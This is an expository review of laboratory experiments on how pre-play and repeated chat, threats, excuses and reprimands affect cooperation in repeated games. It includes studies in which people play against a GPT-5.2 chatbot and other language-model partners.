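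The teams rarely planned for every eventuality. They typically decided to cooperate a few times and go back to defecting if the other team did not follow, and they improvised when something unexpected happened. As a result, the estimation method put more weight on versions of tit-for-tat, whereas the discussions pointed to versions of grim trigger. Teams that seemed to be copying their opponent's last move were often trying to coordinate with it again. Some teams planned to defect around the tenth round because they thought the game was due to end, although the chance of another round never changed. Cooper and Kagel also found no evidence that teams deliberately chose at random, but some of the strategies that fit the Konstanz choices involve randomising.

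This improvisation helps explain why one chat was not enough under noise. In Konstanz, most partners also agreed only to cooperate, without settling how to respond to a bad signal. When the agreement ran into trouble, they could work out a response together only if they could still talk.

Many teams began by defecting, mainly because they feared that the other team would defect. When they later switched to cooperating, they talked about leading by example, hoping that a few costly rounds would persuade the other team to join in. One player regretted that teams couldn't send messages: "if we could just send them like one sentence we'd have it made." These reasons concern what the opponent will do, as the belief-based account predicts. They provide less evidence about how a conversation would affect people's feelings towards an opponent, because the opposing teams never talked to each other.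 Players may also have found it easier to justify a choice to a teammate by its earnings than by sympathy for strangers.

Talking to a teammate raised cooperation with the opponent. Over the session, mutual cooperation in first rounds rose from 10% to 55% among teams and from 19% to 37% among individuals. When Cooper and Kagel gave each player a silent partner who shared the earnings but had no say, players behaved almost the same as individuals playing alone. Discussion may have helped teams see that mutual cooperation paid more in the long run. Partners who chat before a supergame may teach each other the same thing. If so, part of the effect of talk comes from a better understanding of the game, even if neither player becomes fonder of the other.

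### Excuses after a bad signal

Dvorak and Fehrler had two assistants sort the chats from Konstanz into 72 categories, and counted a label only when both assistants had applied it. Before the first round, about half of the participants proposed that both cooperate, and almost every pair included someone who made this proposal. In the last three supergames, between 6% and 12% of participants with a single chat made an explicit promise, and hardly anyone threatened to punish a defection.

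In game-theoretic models, repeated talk can help players coordinate punishment. Under private monitoring, a player who is confident that her partner cooperated should treat a bad signal as an accident and ignore it. But if everyone ignores bad signals, defection goes unpunished. Players can avoid this by announcing their signals after every round, so that both know when a punishment is due. For this to work, the accuser must not profit from a false report. In Dvorak and Fehrler's equilibrium, a reported bad signal can lead to a round or two of mutual defection, after which the accused player cooperates while the accuser defects. The accuser's loss from the mutual defection exactly offsets her gain from exploiting the accused.

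Participants shared their signals but did not use this scheme. When a pair with a clean record got its first bad signal, the player who received it mentioned it 64% of the time under private monitoring and 48% under public monitoring, where both players could see it. Fewer than 2% of participants then proposed that one player cooperate while the other defected. Participants talked less about other subjects, and nearly a fifth expressed disappointment. A player accused the other of cheating in 14% of cases under private monitoring and 5% under public monitoring. Players almost never apologized or insulted each other, perhaps because they could blame the computer.

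Excuses were fairly trustworthy. Players who had cooperated, but whose signal came out as a defection, told their partner they had cooperated 30% of the time. Players who had defected made the same claim only 3% of the time under public monitoring and 8% under private monitoring. These rates imply that an excuse raised the chance that an apparent defection was an accident from about 30% to 83% under public monitoring, and from about 27% to 61% under private monitoring. Excuses were much less informative in the Nottingham games of Arechar and colleagues, where defectors had to either admit defecting or lie. In a free chat, most defectors said nothing about what they had done, so a claim to have cooperated was more believable.

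A regression in the appendix implies that, after a bad signal under private monitoring, both players went on to cooperate in about 32% of cases if neither mentioned the signal or claimed to have cooperated. The figure was about 66% if the player who saw the signal brought it up. Someone who had already decided to retaliate had little reason to mention it, so the conversation may not have caused all of this difference. Still, the talk after a bad signal mostly supplied information about what had happened. A player who learns that a defection was an accident has a reason to keep cooperating without becoming more generous.

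### Why renegotiation should undermine an agreement

The Konstanz players mostly dealt with accidents. When one player has plainly cheated, a second conversation can weaken the threat of punishment. Suppose two partners agree to play grim trigger. Once someone has defected, both would do better to forget the matter and start again than to carry out the punishment. If they can talk, they will probably agree to start again. A player who foresees this has no reason to fear the punishment and will cheat.

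Some punishments avoid this difficulty because the victim prefers them to forgiving at once. With perfect monitoring in the Konstanz game, partners could agree that a cheater must cooperate in the next round while the victim defects, after which both cooperate. From that round on, the victim expects 35 + 0.8 × 135 = 143 points, compared with 135 from forgiving at once. The cheater expects 3 + 0.8 × 135 = 111 points, compared with 107.8 from refusing and facing the same demand a round later.

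Cooper and Kühn's game offers no such way out. Two participants at Case Western Reserve University each choose low, medium or high, which stand for the prices of competing firms, and then choose again under different payoffs. The table lists a player's earnings in points.

| Own choice | Period 1, partner low | Period 1, partner medium | Period 1, partner high | Period 2, partner low | Period 2, partner medium | Period 2, partner high |
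|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

Two players who choose high in both periods earn 60 + 120 = 180 points each. A player who undercuts with medium in the first period earns 114 in that period, and her total is 234 if both then choose high, 204 if both choose medium, and 144 if both choose low. Only the threat of low deters cheating. Both choosing low is also an equilibrium in the second period, because a player who expects low does best to choose low, so the threat can work if both players understand that cheating will lead to it. But if they can talk between the periods, they should agree on high whatever has happened, because it earns each of them 120 instead of 30. Cheating would then go unpunished, and collusion in the first period should collapse.

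### Threats, promises and fixed messages

Each of Cooper and Kühn's 346 participants played up to 20 of these two-period games, always with a randomly drawn partner. In the first ten games nobody could communicate, and by the tenth 86% chose low in the first period. After that, a control group continued without messages and four other groups could communicate. One could send only a suggestion for the first period, chosen from a menu. Another could also suggest what to do in the second period, depending on whether the partners had followed the first suggestion. The other two could write freely, one before the first period only and one before both periods.

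| | Menu, first period | Menu, with responses | Free chat before period 1 | Free chat before both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agreed on first-period choices (%) | 51 | 55 | 98 | 100 |
| Victims of cheating who chose high in period 2 (%) | 9 | 33 | 45 | 65 |
| Average gain from cheating, games 11 and 12 (points) | 19 | 26 | 31 | 10 |
| Average gain from cheating, late games (points) | 36 | 43 | 12 | 35 |

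All four kinds of message increased collusion at first. With the menus, collusion then died away, and only 12% chose high in the last game even where players could specify a response to cheating. With free chat before the first period, collusion fell until the seventeenth game and then recovered, and 72% chose high in the last game. With free chat before both periods, collusion started high and stayed high, contrary to the theory. The menu groups punished cheating most severely but colluded least, so severe punishment was not enough to sustain collusion. Players in those groups could expect their partners to cheat, whatever they did themselves.

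In the group that could chat only before the first period, receiving an explicit threat to choose low after cheating lowered the probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Receiving a promise had no significant effect. Subjects who sent such a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who sent a promise of trustworthy behaviour were 19 points less likely. The effect of received threats fits the belief-based account best, because a threat gives a selfish partner reason to expect punishment for cheating and is not a friendly gesture. The results for senders are harder to interpret, because people who think of threatening a partner probably understand the game better, and people who promise may already intend to cooperate.

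Players using the menus threatened more often than those in the free chats (24% of pairs against 18%), but 90% of their threats were to choose medium. A cheater who faces that response earns 204 points, more than the 180 for keeping the agreement, so the threat gives her no reason to keep it. People who received such threats cheated as often as others. In the free chats, every explicit threat was to choose low. A player who compares payoffs should respond to the severe threat and ignore the mild one, but a taste for cooperation or a dislike of breaking one's word would not obviously produce that difference.

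Threats cannot explain why free chat worked from the start, because participants received explicit threats only four times in the first two games with chat before the first period. Players who reached an agreement colluded more, and free chat led nearly all players to agree, but this does not show whether they trusted the agreement or felt bound by it.

### Forgiveness and the price of a reprimand

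When partners could talk again after one of them had cheated, they usually tried to renegotiate. Someone suggested choosing high in 89% of these conversations, and 64% of those pairs then did, compared with 14% of pairs in which nobody suggested it. The cheater apologised in roughly half of the conversations and offered a justification almost as often.

A victim who forgives a cheater in this game may be acting entirely in her own interest, and may still mind what he did. Choosing high instead of medium earns her 24 points more if he also chooses high, and 86 points less if he chooses medium. Considering only those two possibilities, she should choose high if she is at least 78% sure that he will. An apology followed by a proposal to choose high can raise her confidence, and he has a reason to keep his word, since high is also his best reply to high.

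Easy forgiveness made cheating profitable. In the fifteenth and sixteenth games, people who broke an agreement earned 35 points more on average than those who kept it, yet collusion remained stable. Cooper and Kühn attribute this stability to scolding, which the theory leaves out. Of the victims, 73% told the cheater off, often in strong language. One wrote "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." A player who hates being scolded may prefer to keep the agreement even when cheating would earn more.

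At 130 points to the dollar, cheating gained a player about 27 cents. If she expects a reprimand 73% of the time, the reprimand must feel as bad as losing 48 points, or about 37 cents, to cancel that gain. Such a dislike is a preference, but people may bring it to the laboratory, in which case the second conversation only gives the players they cheated a way to act on it. Messages that hurt in this way affect players' wellbeing directly, so they are not cheap talk in Farrell and Rabin's sense, even though they leave the money payoffs unchanged.

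Cooper and Kühn support their explanation by dividing the participants who could chat before both periods into 56 who never received a reprimand and 20 who received at least one. The first group cheated on 2% of its collusive agreements and the second on 49%. Part of this difference is inevitable, because people who rarely cheat have little chance of being scolded. Among the 20, cheating rose slightly after a reprimand, to 52%. If reprimands deter anyone, they deter people who have not yet received one, and the experiment could not measure how much those people would have minded being reprimanded.

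Mistaken beliefs could also have kept the 56 honest. Someone who never cheats does not find out that a cheated partner would probably forgive her, and may go on expecting partners to choose low after being cheated. She would only occasionally have seen forgiveness from the victim's side, when a partner cheated her. Because cheating was profitable on average, the desire for money cannot explain the stable collusion if beliefs were accurate, but it still might if they were wrong.

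Experiments with fixed messages suggest that a second conversation helps when people can reprimand a cheater. In a follow-up, Cooper and Kühn let players send a fixed message between the periods, which allowed renegotiation but no scolding. Collusion was no higher or lower than with the menu that included responses. They also cite a similar experiment by Andersson and Wengström in which renegotiation by fixed messages lowered cooperation, as the theory predicts.

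Fear of a reprimand could also account for some of the cooperation in Vienna, where Kartal and Müller let partners chat before every round. A betrayed partner could complain if the supergame continued, which happened half the time. At the rate and strength calculated above, the expected reprimand would cost a defector about 13 cents, more than the 8 or 9 cents she gained by defecting. The two groups of participants differed and the 37-cent figure is only rough, but a fixed dislike of being told off could help explain why chat players cooperated more than second movers who had already seen cooperation. It could not explain the Potsdam results, because Andres's players could not chat after play began.

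Experimenters could separate the effect of reprimands from that of restored trust by changing when partners talk. They could tell partners in advance that they may talk before the first round and again only after the supergame ends. The last conversation could not repair trust, clear up an accident or undo a punishment, because no decisions would remain. If these players still cooperated more than players who could talk only before the first round, they would probably be trying to avoid what their partner might say.

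## Chatting with a machine partner: Anwar and Georgalos's experiment

People generally credit computer programs with less feeling than humans, so they should feel less guilty about letting a program down and mind its reprimands less. If communication raises cooperation through guilt, affection or fear of a scolding, it should work less well when the partner is a program. If it instead works by settling which strategy each side will play, it should work about as well with a program as with a person, provided the program does what it says.

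The comparison only partly separates the two accounts. A player who dislikes breaking her word to anyone may keep a promise to a machine, so finding that talk has the same effect with human and machine partners would not rule out a lying cost. A smaller effect with machines would not prove that guilt matters, because people may expect a machine to play differently or may doubt its messages.

An earlier, simpler program called S# built cooperation with people in a variety of repeated games when it could send them messages, and often failed when it could not, according to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*. Without messages, S# cooperated far better with similar machines than with people. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), between 60% and 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner did the same and kept to it, whether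 the partner was a human or an AI.

### The experiment in Lancaster and Birmingham

Anwar and Georgalos let people talk freely to a chatbot in an indefinitely repeated game. Their 234 participants each played seven supergames of Dvorak and Fehrler's Konstanz game (T, R, P and S at 37, 30, 17 and 0, δ = 0.8) without its errors. In this version, a selfish player does better with grim trigger than by always defecting if they believe there is more than a 27% chance that their partner plays grim trigger too. Most participants played with GPT-5.2, a large language model made by OpenAI, and knew this from the instructions. One group could not talk to it, one chatted with it before the first round only, and one chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played with other participants and chatted with them before every round. The AI began each supergame with no memory of earlier ones.

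| Percentages | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' cooperation, all rounds | 49 | 84 | 85 | 76 |
| Participants' cooperation, first rounds | 58 | 92 | 89 | 83 |
| Participants' cooperation, last three supergames | 55 | 84 | 83 | 80 |

Cooperation with the AI was about 36 points higher with chat than without it. Chatting before every round added only 0.6 points to the effect of a single chat (p = 0.890), whereas it had added 11 points between humans in Konstanz. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to renegotiate after a defection, and that they had little to renegotiate with the AI because it cooperated in the first round of almost every supergame. The result would also fit the idea that repeated chat deters defection by exposing defectors to scolding, since people may not mind being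 scolded by a program.

With chat before every round, both players cooperated in 83% of rounds with the AI and 69% of rounds between humans. Much of that 14-point gap comes from the partner's choices, because when a participant cooperated, the AI also cooperated about 98% of the time and a human partner about 90% of the time. Participants' own cooperation rate was 8.4 points higher with the AI (p = 0.051), and the difference was 3 points in the last three supergames (p = 0.562). There is no sign that people who can talk cooperate less with a machine than with a person, though the test treats participants as independent, and human partners influence each other.

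The two groups that chatted with the AI, 126 people in total, played in Lancaster, while the other 108 people played in Birmingham. This weakens both main comparisons, because the effect of chatting with the AI and the difference between an AI and a human partner could each partly reflect differences between the laboratories. The chats also differed in length. Only the comparison between one chat and repeated chat with the AI was made within one laboratory.

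A more important gap for the dispute is that no human pairs played without chat, so Anwar and Georgalos cannot say whether chat raises cooperation more between humans than with a machine. If chat raised cooperation between humans by the same 36 points, people in Birmingham would have cooperated with a silent human partner about 40% of the time. A lower rate would mean that chat did more between humans, as we would expect if chat works through guilt or affection. In Konstanz the rate without chat was 26%, but errors made cooperation riskier there, so the Birmingham rate would probably have been higher than 26% and could have been above or below 40%.

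### What the chat told participants

The AI nearly always cooperated in the first round, even when it could not chat, so participants could learn this from play alone. After two or three supergames, a selfish participant's belief that the AI would cooperate should have been well above the 27% she needed to cooperate herself. Yet participants who could not chat defected in 42% of first rounds.

The 27% threshold is based on the assumption that a partner who cooperates will also retaliate. Someone who thinks a helpful machine will cooperate whatever she does expects 185 points from always defecting (37 in each of five expected rounds) and only 150 from cooperating. Suppose she is sure that the AI will open with cooperation but thinks it will retaliate with probability r if she defects. Cooperating earns her 45 points more than defecting if the AI would retaliate and 35 fewer if it would not,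 so she should cooperate when 45r ≥ 35(1 − r), or when r is at least about 0.44. She cannot learn anything about r from seeing the AI open with cooperation.

The chatbot gave her that information at once. It threatened to punish defection in 96% of its chats before the first round, and in 51% it described something close to tit-for-tat. Participants made such threats in 11% of those chats, and human partners never threatened each other. The chatbot's threats were broadly accurate. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that tit-for-tat and grim trigger together accounted for 90% of its strategies after a single chat.

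If chat worked this way, it changed participants' beliefs about what would follow a defection. Their trust in the partner's first move had little room to rise. The chatbot also reasoned about payoffs in 78% of its pre-play chats, while human partners did so in about 6% of theirs, so some participants may have learned from it that cooperation earns more over a supergame. Experimenters could test both possibilities by replacing the chat with one fixed sentence stating the AI's rule, with no chance to reply. If cooperation rose as much as it does with a chat, participants would have needed neither a conversation nor a promise of their own.

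### Who kept the promises

Anwar and Georgalos find that speakers almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats to punish only about half the time. With chat before every round, speakers who said they would cooperate if their partner did cooperated 98% of the time when the partner had cooperated or had not yet moved, compared with 94% with a single chat. Speakers who threatened to punish a defection defected on half of the 108 occasions when their partner had defected in the previous round.

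The figures on kept promises combine those made by people and by the chatbot, GPT-5.2, which made at least 95% of the conditional promises. They therefore mostly show that GPT-5.2 kept its promises, though Anwar and Georgalos take them as a sign that people feel bound by commitments even to a machine.

Participants made simpler promises, such as saying they would cooperate, in 39% of their chats before the first round. The published counts imply that they kept at least 83% of those promises, and the true figure cannot be much higher, because the chatbot kept nearly all of its own. Overall, participants cooperated in 92% of these first rounds. Participants who promised the machine they would cooperate were therefore no more likely to do so than those who did not, which gives little support to a lying cost.

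The chatbot also made nearly all the threats, and it may not have broken some of those it seemed to drop. After a defection, it could offer a fresh start and threaten to punish the next defection, so cooperating would then be consistent with what it had said. Even a threat carried out half the time is just enough to deter a selfish player in this game. If she always defects and the chatbot retaliates in half of the later rounds, she expects 37 points in the first round and an average of 27 in each of the next four, for a total of 145, compared with 150 from cooperating.

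### Why the first version found less trust

In the March version, Anwar and Georgalos drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same 126 people who had chatted with the AI. They had no human pairs of their own, so they compared these participants with the pairs in Konstanz. In the last three supergames, cooperation among the Konstanz pairs was 94% with one chat and 99% with repeated chat, compared with 82% or 83% with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with an AI but do not come to trust it as they trust each other.

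The October version added the participants in Birmingham, where human partners cooperated only 80% of the time in the last three supergames. The gap closed because cooperation between humans was lower, while people facing the AI behaved the same. It is unclear why human pairs cooperated so much more in Konstanz, particularly as errors made cooperation harder to justify there. Still, the comparison is weak evidence about trust in machines, because its sign depends on which group of humans is used as the benchmark.

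The evidence from the chats changed too. In March, Anwar and Georgalos had two language models sort the messages and reported that people sent fewer emotional and social messages to the AI than to a human. In October they sorted the messages by written rules instead, and checked these against their own reading of 200 conversations. By that method, participants wrote something social or emotional in 18% to 19% of their chats with the AI and in 9% of their chats with a human. People may be friendly to a chatbot without caring what happens to it, but the chats are no longer evidence that conversations with it were unusually cold.

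The estimated strategies are harder to interpret, because the AI so rarely defected first that unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are hard to distinguish. In October, with chat before every round, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation against the AI and tit-for-tat against a human. At face value, this would mean that people trusted the machine more, but a selfish player who expects tit-for-tat also does best to cooperate in every round. In March, Anwar and Georgalos had estimated unconditional cooperation with the AI at 40% over all supergames but at 12% in the last three, where no strategy had more than 22%. After a single chat, grim trigger was the most common strategy in both sets of supergames (56% and 49%), which they had read as a sign of defensiveness.

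### Guilt toward machines

Other experiments give clearer evidence that people feel less obliged to a machine. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, studied one-shot games without communication. In one game, the first player could trust the second, who then chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. Americans in the second role chose the equal split 75% of the time when the first player was human and 34% when it was an AI. They had already seen the first player's choice, so different expectations cannot explain the gap.

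Americans who had exploited a human rated their guilt at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and those who had exploited an AI rated it at 0.7. People in Japan felt about equally guilty about exploiting humans and AIs, with an average rating of 2.5 for the AI, and they returned trust to the two at similar rates (66% for humans and 56% for AIs). The Japanese sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Karpus and colleagues could measure guilt only among people who had exploited a partner, and those who would have felt guiltiest had presumably cooperated. Nobody received the AI's points, so people had little reason to feel guilty about taking them.

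The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes from such findings that responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate are separable parts of cooperation. Beliefs may still explain some of the "machine penalty", the lower cooperation that people often show toward machines. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) attributes lower cooperation with an AI to people seeing it as less trustworthy and cooperative, though the ratings were close, at 2.08 for AI and 2.25 for humans on a scale from 0 to 4.

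People still feel less obliged to a machine than to a human after exchanging messages with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Some partners were human, and others were versions of GPT-4 instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The cooperative version always kept its promises, and participants rated it as more trustworthy than humans. But they cooperated with it less than with humans and broke their promises to it more often. A purely belief-based account would predict more cooperation with the more trusted partner. The result makes sense if people mind cheating a machine less, and it suggests that how much they mind breaking a promise depends on who received it.

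People cooperated with the fair version about as often as with humans. They broke their word to it more often, but they also made more agreements with it. Wang and colleagues paid participants for accurate estimates of how often others in their treatment cooperated, and these estimates were higher among people paired with fair agents than among people paired with humans. However, the others in an AI treatment were people facing the same machine, so the estimates do not measure what participants expected of their own partners.

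Only one of these experiments had the full set of groups that Anwar and Georgalos lacked. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 192 people played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a human or a language model, and half of them could communicate. Cooperation was 10 to 15 percentage points lower with the language model, and communication raised the likelihood of cooperation by 88% with both kinds of partner. Communication neither closed nor widened the gap. If it worked mainly through guilt toward the partner, it should have raised cooperation more with humans.

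In a single round, communication must have worked through some motive besides money, perhaps a taste for mutual cooperation that people extend to machines. The experiment found that communication had an equal effect with human and machine partners, but it could have missed a considerably larger effect with humans. Each of the four groups had about 48 people, so the difference between the two effects has a standard error of roughly 14 percentage points.

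The evidence that people feel less guilt towards machines comes from games in which exploiting a partner pays. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, a participant who defected on a retaliating chatbot expected to lose 45 points, or £3.60 if the computer drew that supergame for payment, so she had reason to cooperate even if she felt no guilt. Their results are therefore compatible with guilt playing a large role between humans in games where exploitation pays. Kartal and Müller's Vienna payoffs would make a better test, because under them a selfish player loses by cooperating even with a partner she trusts completely. If a chat with a machine still moved first-round cooperation from 17% towards 79%, concern for the partner's feelings could hardly be the reason.
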